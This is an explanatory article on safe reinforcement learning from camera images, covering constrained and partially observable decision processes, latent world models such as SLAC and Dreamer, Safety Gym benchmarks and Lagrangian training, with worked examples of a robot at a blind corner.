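# Safe reinforcement learning from pixels: reward, safety constraints and hidden state

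## What problem does a safe agent face when it sees only images?

Safe reinforcement learning from pixels is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, usually by steering a real or simulated robot) learns by trial and error, sees the world only through a camera, and has to keep harmful events below a set limit while it pursues a task. The images are typically only 64 by 64 pixels in colour, but each still holds 12,288 numbers. They are also incomplete, since a camera that points forward does not show what is behind the robot or around the next corner. The field combines two older problems, how to pursue a goal under a safety limit and how to act on an incomplete view. Much of the difficulty comes from the combination, because an agent can only avoid a danger that its past or present images give it some reason to expect.

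### Rewards, policies and critics

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being told which action is right. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the reward return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

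Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. Discounting gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the discounted reward that the policy will collect from a given situation onward. The policy can then get feedback on an action immediately, without waiting for the episode to end.

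The mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" stands for the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. For a robot in a cluttered room, a suitable state would hold the position and speed of the robot and of every object around it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected discounted return,

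E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. In an MDP the agent sees the state directly. It needs no memory, and it can always do as well as possible with a deterministic policy, one that picks the same action whenever the state is the same. Add a safety limit and a camera, and neither of those conveniences survives.

### Why harm gets a signal of its own

The simplest way to make such an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it does harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that safety does not belong in the reward. A designer usually has a requirement in mind, such as a maximum number of collisions, and would have to guess the penalty that meets it, because no formula gives that penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour,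 and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even if a fixed penalty eventually yields a safe policy, it does not account for the harm done along the way. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Under a penalty, the agent keeps giving up reward for ever smaller reductions in harm, even past that point.

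The alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, whose theory Altman (1999) set out in the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP has a separate cost function c(s, a), which is often 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, and a budget d, the highest average cost per episode that the designer will accept. The agent maximises expected reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within d. Altman works with occupation measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so for small problems a computer can find the best policy by solving a linear program, a routine type of optimisation problem.

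Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it produces an unsafe agent just as surely as an error in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that the methods used to learn rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. This seems plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and their experiments do not test it.

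### When the camera misses part of the state

A CMDP still assumes that the agent sees the true state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for problems with hidden state from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as an MDP, but the agent receives an observation o instead of the true state s, with probability Z(o | s).

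Very different states can produce the same image. A corridor with nothing in it looks just like a corridor with a vase slightly below the camera's field of view. The best action may therefore depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and that history grows with every step. The usual remedy is to summarise it in a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and new observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

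b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum on the right predicts the new state by considering each state the agent might have been in and where action a would have led from there. The factor Z(o | s′) then corrects the prediction, raising the probability of states that make the new observation likely and lowering the rest. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting belief keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so a policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

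The formula needs exact values of T and Z and a sum over all states. An agent that learns from images can't get these values or compute this sum. In practice, it replaces the belief with a latent state, a compact vector that a trained network infers from past images and actions.

Put the cost budget and the hidden state together, and the result is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or CPOMDP. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, state the pixel problem in this form:

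maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σₜ cₜ ] < d,

where π chooses each action from the history of images and actions. The cost, however, still depends on the true state. A robot that backs into a vase incurs the cost whether or not the vase ever appeared in an image.

Exact solutions are feasible only for small cases. Planning in a POMDP is intractable in general, even with a perfect model (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*), and an agent that has to learn the model can need exponentially many trials in the worst case. Guarantees for learning in CPOMDPs are therefore limited. Zaccaria and colleagues prove the first finite-time bounds that cover lost reward and excess cost together, for an agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent observations and actions. Their proof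 assumes that old information fades. Specifically, whenever two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs must move closer by at least a fixed fraction. This assumption is harder to justify when a stationary hazard has passed out of view, because the agent's earlier observations of it remain just as relevant.

### A blind corner

For example, a robot approaches a blind corner that hides an obstacle with probability 0.2. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 but incurs a cost of 1 if the obstacle is there. Driving slowly earns 6 and incurs no cost. The cost budget is 0.1 per corner, so the robot is allowed to hit an obstacle at one corner in ten on average.

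Without a camera, the robot has only the 20% prior. Driving fast every time has an expected cost of 0.2, twice the budget. Driving fast with probability p has an expected cost of 0.2p, which reaches the budget at p = 0.5. The best policy therefore drives fast with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

Now give the robot a camera that reads "obstacle" or "clear" and is right 90% of the time. Four combinations are possible:

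| | Camera reads "obstacle" | Camera reads "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle there (0.2) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Corner free (0.8) | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Belief that the obstacle is there | 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69% | 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7% |

The bottom row uses the belief update. To make the best use of its budget, the robot should first drive fast after "clear" readings, when the risk is lowest. Driving fast after every "clear" reading uses 0.02 of the budget and leaves 0.08. Driving fast with probability q after an "obstacle" reading uses another 0.18q, so the remaining budget allows q = 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44. In total, the robot drives fast at 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.44 ≈ 86% of corners and earns about 9.42.

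The collision rate is the same as before, one corner in ten, but the reward has risen from 8 to 9.42. Better information buys reward at equal safety. How much it buys depends heavily on the budget:

| What the robot knows | Reward at budget 0.1 | Reward at budget 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20% prior | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| The 90% camera reading | 9.42 | 6.00 |
| Whether the obstacle is there | 9.60 | 9.20 |

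With a budget of zero, the camera is useless, because even a "clear" reading leaves a 2.7% chance of a collision. The robot could speed up only if it were certain the way was clear, so it has to crawl around every corner. Any method that aims for zero violations from images faces some version of this problem.

The robot also needs to remember earlier readings. Suppose it stops to take a second reading whose errors are independent of the first. If it reads "obstacle" and then "clear", the probability it assigns to an obstacle returns to exactly 20%, whereas a single "clear" reading lowers it to 2.7%. The risk is about seven times higher in the first case, even though the latest reading is the same.

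Zaccaria and colleagues measured both effects in a seven-by-seven grid. Their agent had to reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells, and it saw only a noisy label such as "edge" or "near-hazard" instead of its position. Under a cost limit of 0.692, the best policy that their approximate planner found for this restricted view earned a reward of 3.426. When the agent could see its position, it could earn 4.162 under the same limit. Removing the limit but keeping the restricted view raised the reward only to 3.898, and the cost nearly doubled, to 1.302. In this grid, then, seeing the state increased the reward more than removing the cost limit did. The learning algorithm also did far better with memory. When it used only the latest label, its policies earned 1.599 on average and exceeded the limit by 0.682. When it also used the four preceding labels and actions, they earned 3.329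 and exceeded the limit by 0.237. But longer windows require much larger tables. A window of five labels and four actions already has 800,000 possible contents, and nobody can build a table of every possible window for camera images.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

At the corner, the best policy chooses its speed at random after an "obstacle" reading, and this isn't specific to the numbers in the example. The best deterministic policy within the budget for a robot with this camera is to drive fast on "clear" and slowly on "obstacle", which earns 8.96 and leaves four fifths of the budget unused. Randomising lets the robot use the rest.

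The need for randomness is limited, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (*Operations Research*) proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The theorem covers finite problems with a visible state, but a robot that meets one such corner after another can treat the camera reading as its state. With one cost limit, it then needs to randomise at no more than one camera reading. Hogewind and colleagues cite the need for randomness as a reason to prefer a learning algorithm whose policy is random by design.

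The corner example also supports the complaint about penalties. If the designer replaces the budget with a penalty w on each collision, then after an "obstacle" reading, driving fast is worth 10 − 0.69w and driving slowly is worth 6. With w below about 5.8, the robot always drives fast and hits something at one corner in five. With w just above 5.8, it slows down at every "obstacle" reading, and the rate drops to one in fifty. No penalty singles out the one-in-ten rate that the designer asked for. Many constrained methods also use a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust it during training according to whether the policy exceeds its budget.

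### What a limit on average cost permits

Under the optimal policy, the robot collides at ten out of every 100 corners, and eight of those collisions follow an "obstacle" reading. In those eight cases, the robot drives fast even though its belief puts the chance of a collision at 69%, nearly seven times the budget. The constraint permits this because it applies only to the average over all corners, so low-risk corners can offset high-risk ones.

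Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Their example is a rover that has to choose between two cave tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected cost. Tunnel A offers more reward, but with probability 0.5 it contains rocks that damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. If an observation raises the rover's belief in rocks to 0.8, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, which is over the limit. The optimal CPOMDP policy still enters tunnel A, because the constraint applies only to the expected cost at the start, which was within the limit. A rover that replanned after the observation would choose tunnel B, contradicting its original plan.

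Ho and colleagues stress that the problem statement is at fault, so a better algorithm would only find the self-destructive policy more reliably. Banning random policies does not help either, because deterministic ones can behave in the same way. They propose applying the limit again at every point the agent can reach, so that the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the budget, given what the agent has observed by then. They prove that at least one optimal policy is then deterministic.

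At the blind corner, this rule allows fast driving on "clear" and forbids it on "obstacle". The reward falls from 9.42 to 8.96, and collisions fall from ten in a hundred to two. A stricter rule that allowed no possibility of a collision would reduce the reward to 6, and Ho and colleagues consider such worst-case limits too conservative for an agent that is never quite sure of its state. Other rules limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. Hogewind and colleagues nonetheless use the plain average in their work from pixels, as do As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*. Satisfying the constraint in these methods therefore means keeping the average cost over all episodes within the limit.

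### The Safety Gym tasks

Both groups test their methods in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues designed. Later papers also use newer benchmarks. Safety Gym has 18 environments with safety constraints. Because training on all of them takes a lot of computation, Ray and colleagues recommend using six, known as SG6, which include every robot, every task and both levels of difficulty.

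| Environment | Robot | Task | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazards |
| PointGoal2 | Point | Reach a series of goals | Entering more hazards; touching vases |
| PointButton1 | Point | Press the highlighted button | Entering hazards; touching gremlins; pressing a wrong button |
| PointPush1 | Point | Push a box to a goal | Entering hazards |
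| CarGoal1 | Car | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazards |
| DoggoGoal1 | Doggo | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazards |

Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a plane. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve joint controls, so it must first learn to walk. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can pass through without resistance. Vases are fragile blocks, and gremlins are moving objects. The reward includes bonuses for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. Each step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

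In these tasks, reward conflicts with safety. Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms without information about cost, and both earned high reward by acting unsafely. When given a cost limit, versions of the same algorithms came close to staying within it on SG6, but earned only 38% and 47% as much reward as the versions without a limit.

Those agents used a simulated lidar rather than a camera. The lidar is a range sensor that detects each kind of object separately, in all directions around the robot. Hogewind et al. and As et al. replace the sensor readings with 64 by 64 colour images from the robot's point of view, which makes the same six tasks partially observable. The field of view is narrow, so goals and hazards are often outside it. Doggo gets no readings of its own joint angles. In PointPush1, the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the agent must rely on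 what it remembers of the hazards ahead.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the standard budget is 25, so a policy may be in unsafe contact for an average of 2.5% of its steps. At the blind corner, the budget was a collision probability, and As and colleagues point out that a cost which marks harmful states can be read as a bound on the probability of visiting them. A budget of 25 is uninformative as such a bound, because no probability exceeds 1. It limits only the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets it, and so does one with 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest.

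Papers on Safety Gym usually report three measures:

- the average reward return, over test episodes in which the agent does not learn;
- the average cost return over the same episodes, for comparison with the budget of 25;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the budget below any agent that respects it, regardless of reward. Hogewind and colleagues average over ten test episodes at each evaluation, and As and colleagues also average over ten. That is a small sample when the cost may be concentrated in a few bad episodes. A single episode with 250 unsafe steps raises the average by 25, which is the entire budget.

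The cost rate measures safety throughout training, because a policy that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage while learning. A run whose average cost equals the budget has a cost rate of 0.025, which amounts to 25,000 unsafe steps in a million. Ray and colleagues concede that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The unsafe steps harm nobody in a simulator but would do harm on a physical robot, and As and colleagues leave open how an agent could satisfy its constraints while it is still learning.

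## How does a latent-variable model turn images into a usable state?

A latent-variable model is a group of neural networks that condenses past images and actions into a few hundred numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. These numbers form the latent state, which the agent uses in place of the exact belief.

### Too many pixels and too few rewards

If each of the 12,288 values in an image has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has 29,593 digits. An agent will practically never receive the same image twice, so it can't learn by recording what worked for each one. This problem is usually called the curse of dimensionality. The number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of values that describe each case.

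The hidden state causes the same trouble. If the state consists of a robot's position and heading and the positions of ten objects, it has 23 numbers. Even a crude grid with ten levels for each number gives 10²³ states, and the exact belief update would have to sum over all of them.

A neural network can generalise from one image to similar ones, but it needs a training signal. Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* that reward is a poor signal for this, because a good policy needs a good representation of the image, but the representation only gets useful feedback once the policy or critic has learned something. Safety costs are scarcer still, and a policy produces fewer examples of danger as it becomes safer. Images supply 12,288 values to predict at every step, even before the agent has earned any reward. Lee and colleagues therefore train the representation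 by prediction and run the reinforcement learning algorithm on that representation.

### Four networks and one loss

Write zₜ for the latent state at step t. The model has four parts:

- the encoder, q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), infers the new latent state from the old one, the last action and the new image;
- the latent dynamics, p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predict the new latent state without the image;
- the decoder, p(oₜ | zₜ), turns a latent state back into an image;
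- the reward head, p(rₜ | zₜ), predicts the reward.

Each part outputs a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose mean and width come from a network. Training should make the recorded images and rewards as probable as possible under the model. Let x stand for all the images and rewards in a recorded sequence and z for the whole sequence of latent states. The probability of x, given the actions, is then an integral over every latent sequence that could have produced it, and nobody can compute that integral. The way around it is a lower bound:

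log p(x) = log ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz = log E_q[ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

The second step multiplies and divides by q, which turns the integral into an average over latent sequences drawn from the encoder. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more.

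The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. Both q and p are products over time steps, so the bound splits into a sum, and flipping its sign gives the training loss:

L = Σₜ E_q[ −log p(oₜ | zₜ) − log p(rₜ | zₜ) + KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ].

The first term is the reconstruction loss. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance σ², it equals the sum of squared pixel errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Minimizing it forces the latent state to hold the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. The second term does the same for the reward.

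The KL term measures how far the encoder's estimate of the state, which uses the new image, diverges from the dynamics model's prediction, which does not. Minimising it trains the dynamics model to match the encoder's estimates, so that it can later predict future states without images. Encoding a detail that the dynamics model could not predict increases the divergence, so training favours keeping that detail only if it lowers the other terms by more. A larger variance σ² gives pixel errors less weight relative to the KL term. Hogewind and colleagues found that a large value, 0.4, worked best on Safety Gym, whereas Lee and colleagues had preferred smaller values for most of their tasks. A likely reason is that a turning robot's view changes a great deal between steps.

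### SLAC's two-level latent

Lee and colleagues call their method SLAC, for stochastic latent actor-critic. "Stochastic" refers to the latent state, every part of which is a random draw. They split it in two:

- z¹ₜ ~ q(z¹ₜ | oₜ, z²ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) when there is an image, and z¹ₜ ~ p(z¹ₜ | z²ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) when there is none;
- z²ₜ ~ p(z²ₜ | z¹ₜ, z²ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) in both cases.

In the version of SLAC that Hogewind and colleagues adapted for safety, z¹ has 32 dimensions and z² has 200 (256 in the original), so 232 numbers replace the image's 12,288 pixel values. The new image enters only through z¹. The model then draws z² based on z¹, the previous z² and the last action, so z² is the part that carries information from one step to the next. Because the same network draws z² with or without an image, z² adds nothing to the KL term, which therefore penalizes only the information in z¹.

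SLAC uses this latent state to train its critic, but does not use the model to plan by predicting future states. Its policy takes a short history of images and actions as input. Lee and colleagues chose this input because a policy that acts on a single random sample of the latent state may not account for uncertainty about the true state. In their tests, though, the choice of policy input made little difference.

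### The recurrent state-space model

A purely random latent state has a weakness as a memory, because every step redraws it and a fact can get lost in the noise. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, point out that the network could in theory learn to set the noise to zero for facts worth keeping, but that training may not find this solution. Their agent, PlaNet, therefore has a latent state with two parts, a deterministic memory h and a random part z. They call the design a recurrent state-space model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a common structure for learning from pixels. In PlaNet, h has 200 numbers and z has 30. One step goes as follows:

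1. A recurrent network computes the new memory from the old latent state and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predict the random part before the image arrives: p(zₜ | hₜ).
3. The encoder combines the image with the memory and outputs a corrected distribution: q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).
4. The model draws zₜ from the corrected distribution. The pair (hₜ, zₜ) is the new latent state, from which the decoder and the reward head make their predictions.

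The image reaches the memory only through the random draw in step 4. Otherwise, the network could copy image details straight to the decoder and avoid the penalty on information.

To look ahead, the model skips step 3 and samples zₜ from the prediction in step 2. PlaNet does this before each action, in ten rounds of search. Each round tests 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence. One decision therefore takes 120,000 predicted latent states, none of which has to be decoded into an image.

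Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, keeps the recurrent state-space model but replaces the search with a policy and a critic that learn from imagined rollouts. Its third version, DreamerV3, replaces the Gaussian z with a set of discrete categories. It also changes the KL term, as *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) describes. DreamerV3 computes the divergence twice, once to move the dynamics towards the encoder, with weight 1, and once to move the encoder towards the dynamics, with weight 0.1. The dynamics therefore adapt more than the encoder does. The loss ignores any divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so each image can add a small amount of new information without penalty. PlaNet had a similar allowance of 3 nats.

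### In what sense is the latent state a belief?

The steps above mirror the exact belief update. Predicting zₜ from the memory corresponds to the sum over previous states, and correcting it with the image corresponds to the factor Z(o | s′). The loss also encourages an accurate encoder, because the lower bound falls short of log p(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the one that Bayes' rule would give under the learned model.

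The approximation is still loose. The belief is about the learned model's own latent states, which need not correspond to anything in the environment, and its shape is restricted. At the blind corner, a reading of "obstacle" left a 69% chance of an obstacle and a 31% chance of a free path. If one latent coordinate were +1 for "obstacle" and −1 for "free", the best-fitting Gaussian would centre on 0.38, which matches neither case. DreamerV3's categories can represent this split directly. A deterministic memory can also store the probability, but the loss encourages this only as far as it helps predict later images and rewards.

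The agent also usually works with a single draw from the distribution. SLAC's critic treats that draw as the true state, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some benefits of an exact solution, such as acting to reduce uncertainty. A robot at the blind corner might do well to stop for a second camera reading, but such a critic assigns no value to the information gained.

### The original experiments

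Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet came close to the performance of D4PG, a leading method without a world model that had trained for 100,000 episodes. On the walking task, PlaNet scored 951 and D4PG 968. PlaNet did better on one task, making a cheetah run (662 against 524), and clearly worse on another, spinning an object with a finger (700 against 985). SLAC later outperformed PlaNet on four tasks from the same suite, and by a wide margin on four harder ones. Dreamer appeared at about the same time as SLAC and, according to Lee and colleagues, improved further on earlier model-based agents.

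PlaNet did worse without the deterministic part of its latent state and learned nothing without the random part, but in SLAC a fully random latent state did slightly better than one with deterministic paths. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the agents use the model differently. PlaNet predicts many steps ahead without images, so it has to carry information through many random draws, while SLAC only uses latent states that the current image has just corrected. If they are right, deterministic memory matters most for agents that learn or plan from imagined rollouts, and perhaps also for hazards that stay out of view for a long time.

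SLAC's experiments provide little evidence about how well it handles hazards that are out of view. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published SLAC, objected that the paper presents the method as a solution to partial observability but tests it only on tasks where a few consecutive images reveal almost the whole state. In most of these tasks, a fixed camera shows the entire robot, and a single image mainly lacks information about speed. By contrast, a Safety Gym robot has to remember where a hazard was after turning away from it.

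### How a small hazard drops out

The reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally. Suppose a distant hazard covers 2 by 2 pixels, or 12 of the image's 12,288 color values, and differs from the floor by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder outputs bare floor instead, the squared error rises by 12 × 0.3² ≈ 1.1. A typical error of 0.05 in each of the other values gives a total squared error of about 30.7. Omitting the hazard increases the loss as much as raising the error everywhere else from 0.050 to about 0.051. A model with limited capacity can reduce the loss more by reconstructing the walls slightly better than by including the hazard.

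Reconstruction also does not train the model to remember a hazard that will not appear in a later image. If the robot is about to back into a vase that will not return to view, forgetting the vase does not make any future image harder to reconstruct.

In Safe SLAC, Hogewind and colleagues add a cost head, a network that predicts from the latent state whether a step incurs a cost. This adds the term −log p(cₜ | zₜ) to the loss, so even a hazard that covers few pixels matters if it leads to a cost. If the model gives a 2.5% probability to a cost that then occurs, the new term is −ln 0.025 ≈ 3.7 nats. With σ² = 0.4, the missing 2 by 2 patch added only about 1.4 nats to the reconstruction loss. The new term also favors keeping the vase behind the robot in the latent state, since the model can't predict the collision without it. The KL term extends some of this effect to earlier steps, because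 the dynamics can predict the later latent state only if the earlier one contains the relevant information.

This training signal is weak on average, however. If 2.5% of steps are unsafe, a model that always predicts 2.5% has a loss only about 0.12 nats per step higher than a perfect model's, while the pixel errors in the example contribute about 38 nats. A cost head makes the latent state more likely to include information about danger but does not guarantee it. Hogewind and colleagues report no run without the head, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

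Accurate reward prediction doesn't guarantee that a latent state contains the information an agent needs to act safely. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that two histories may lead to the same reward prediction but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A latent state that merges these histories is sufficient for the task, but the agent can't use it to tell which action is safe.

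### Models that do not redraw the image

If reconstruction uses capacity on walls and floor, one remedy is to drop the decoder. The training objective then usually compares the latent state with an embedding, a compressed version of the image produced by the encoder itself. This can lead to collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same vector, which is trivial to predict but contains no information about the image.

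Morihira and colleagues prevent collapse with a loss on correlations. Over a batch of images, each number in the embedding should correlate perfectly with its counterpart computed from the latent state, which rules out a constant vector. It should not correlate with the other numbers computed from that state, which rules out a vector that repeats one fact many times. Their agent, R2-Dreamer, is otherwise the same as DreamerV3. On 20 standard control tasks, the two performed about equally well, and R2-Dreamer trained 1.59 times as fast as the group's own version of DreamerV3.

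Morihira and colleagues then shrank the important objects in five tasks to a few pixels. For example, they reduced a ball to a twelfth of its original size and a target to a third. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks, which supports the argument that reconstruction gives too little weight to small objects. But the small objects all affected the reward, so the reward head and the critic could still train the encoder to represent them. Without a cost head, the encoder would get no such training signal for a small hazard that affects only the cost, and they did not test that case.

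Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, train the memory to predict the embedding of the next image before it arrives. They tested their model in Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements:

| Training signal for the latent state | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Prediction of the next embedding (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
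| The same, but reward prediction does not shape the latent state | 12.7% |
| The same, but without the KL terms | 6.3% |
| Prediction of the agent's actions and future reward (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Matching of altered copies of the image (DreamerPro) | 4.7% |
| No replacement for reconstruction | 3.2% |

Dreamer-CDP roughly matches reconstruction, since the difference between the top two rows is within the noise, although it collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7). The two earlier alternatives fell far behind. In the third row, Hauri and Zenke stopped reward prediction from shaping the latent state, and the score fell by 3.5 points, so predicting a single number per step can noticeably change how useful the latent state is. A cost head should affect the latent state in the same way, though costs are rarer than rewards in most tasks.

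### Encoders trained on other images

Another option is to start from a pretrained vision model, such as DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, or CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with captions. Such an encoder can recognise small objects and unusual lighting that did not appear in the agent's own training. The designer can freeze the encoder or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it with the rest of the agent.

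Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put both encoders into DreamerV3 for a robot arm and a simulated car. The agents did not learn faster. The dynamics took longest to train, and a pre-trained encoder does not supply them. The pre-trained encoders helped when conditions changed in ways absent from training, such as a new table surface or fog and darkness on the road, and they did much better than one trained from scratch when those changes were severe. An earlier study had found them worse than training from scratch, but it used milder changes of kinds that the agents had already met. Jones and colleagues trained each encoder only three times, so small differences mean little. The frozen CLIP encoder did clearly worst at driving. They attribute this to poor information about where things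 are, which is a serious defect when an agent has to avoid hazards.

Fine-tuning only some of an encoder's layers is a compromise between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. Jones and colleagues got the best average results under the most extreme changes by fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) describes a similar method, which freezes the first three layers and trains the last one with the world model. In *WoMAP* (2025), a study of robots that search for objects, fine-tuning DINOv2 made training unstable and the world model worse.

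Leaving the encoder frozen is also risky, because its features may be of little use for choosing actions. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), models built on frozen encoders ranked 32 candidate plans by their predicted outcome. Every model did worse than a random ranking on a task of pushing a block into place, and all but one did worse on a set of robot-arm tasks. Each encoder had a single training run, so the result may not hold for these encoders in general, but it does show that a model can choose badly even when it starts from excellent visual features.

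The most direct evidence on safety comes from Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They compared encoders for safety filters, components that override an action when they judge it unsafe. In a car task from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, a car without a filter spent an average of 61.1 steps per episode in violation and always reached its goal:

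| Encoder in the filter | Violations per episode | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.1 | 100% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 48.6 | 44% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned for safety | 30.7 | 26% |
| Trained from scratch for safety | 36.0 | 28% |

Across three tasks and six encoders, fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 cases. In this car task it also made most filters more conservative, so part of the safety gain came from the car reaching its goal less often. Like a cost head, fine-tuning lets a safety signal change what the encoder keeps. But it also changes the meaning of the latent state, so the dynamics that Tabbara and colleagues had trained with the frozen encoder no longer worked. To predict ahead again, they had to retrain the dynamics, which took one to two days for each encoder and task.

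## How does training trade reward against a safety budget?

A latent state gives the agent a compact input, but the policy still has to learn how much reward to give up for safety. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, whereas a CPOMDP has a reward, a cost and a limit. Most methods that learn from pixels combine these into one objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that changes during training.

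### The multiplier as a price

Write J(π) for the expected reward return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost return and d for the budget. The Lagrangian relaxation replaces the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

If a policy stays within the budget, C(π) − d is at most zero, so the expression is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). If the policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers the expression without limit. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best policy within the budget.

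Training reverses the order and looks for the best policy at a given λ. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, because the remaining term λd does not depend on the policy. The dual update then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below.

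At the blind corner, a robot without a camera that drives fast with probability p earns 6 + 4p and has an expected cost of 0.2p, against a budget of 0.1. The relaxed objective is

6 + 4p − λ(0.2p − 0.1) = 6 + 0.1λ + p(4 − 0.2λ).

The best response is to drive fast every time if λ is below 20 and slowly every time if it is above. The objective then equals 10 − 0.1λ when λ is below 20 and 6 + 0.1λ when it is above. Its minimum is 8, at λ = 20. The best policy within the budget also earns a reward of 8, so reversing the order doesn't change the result here.

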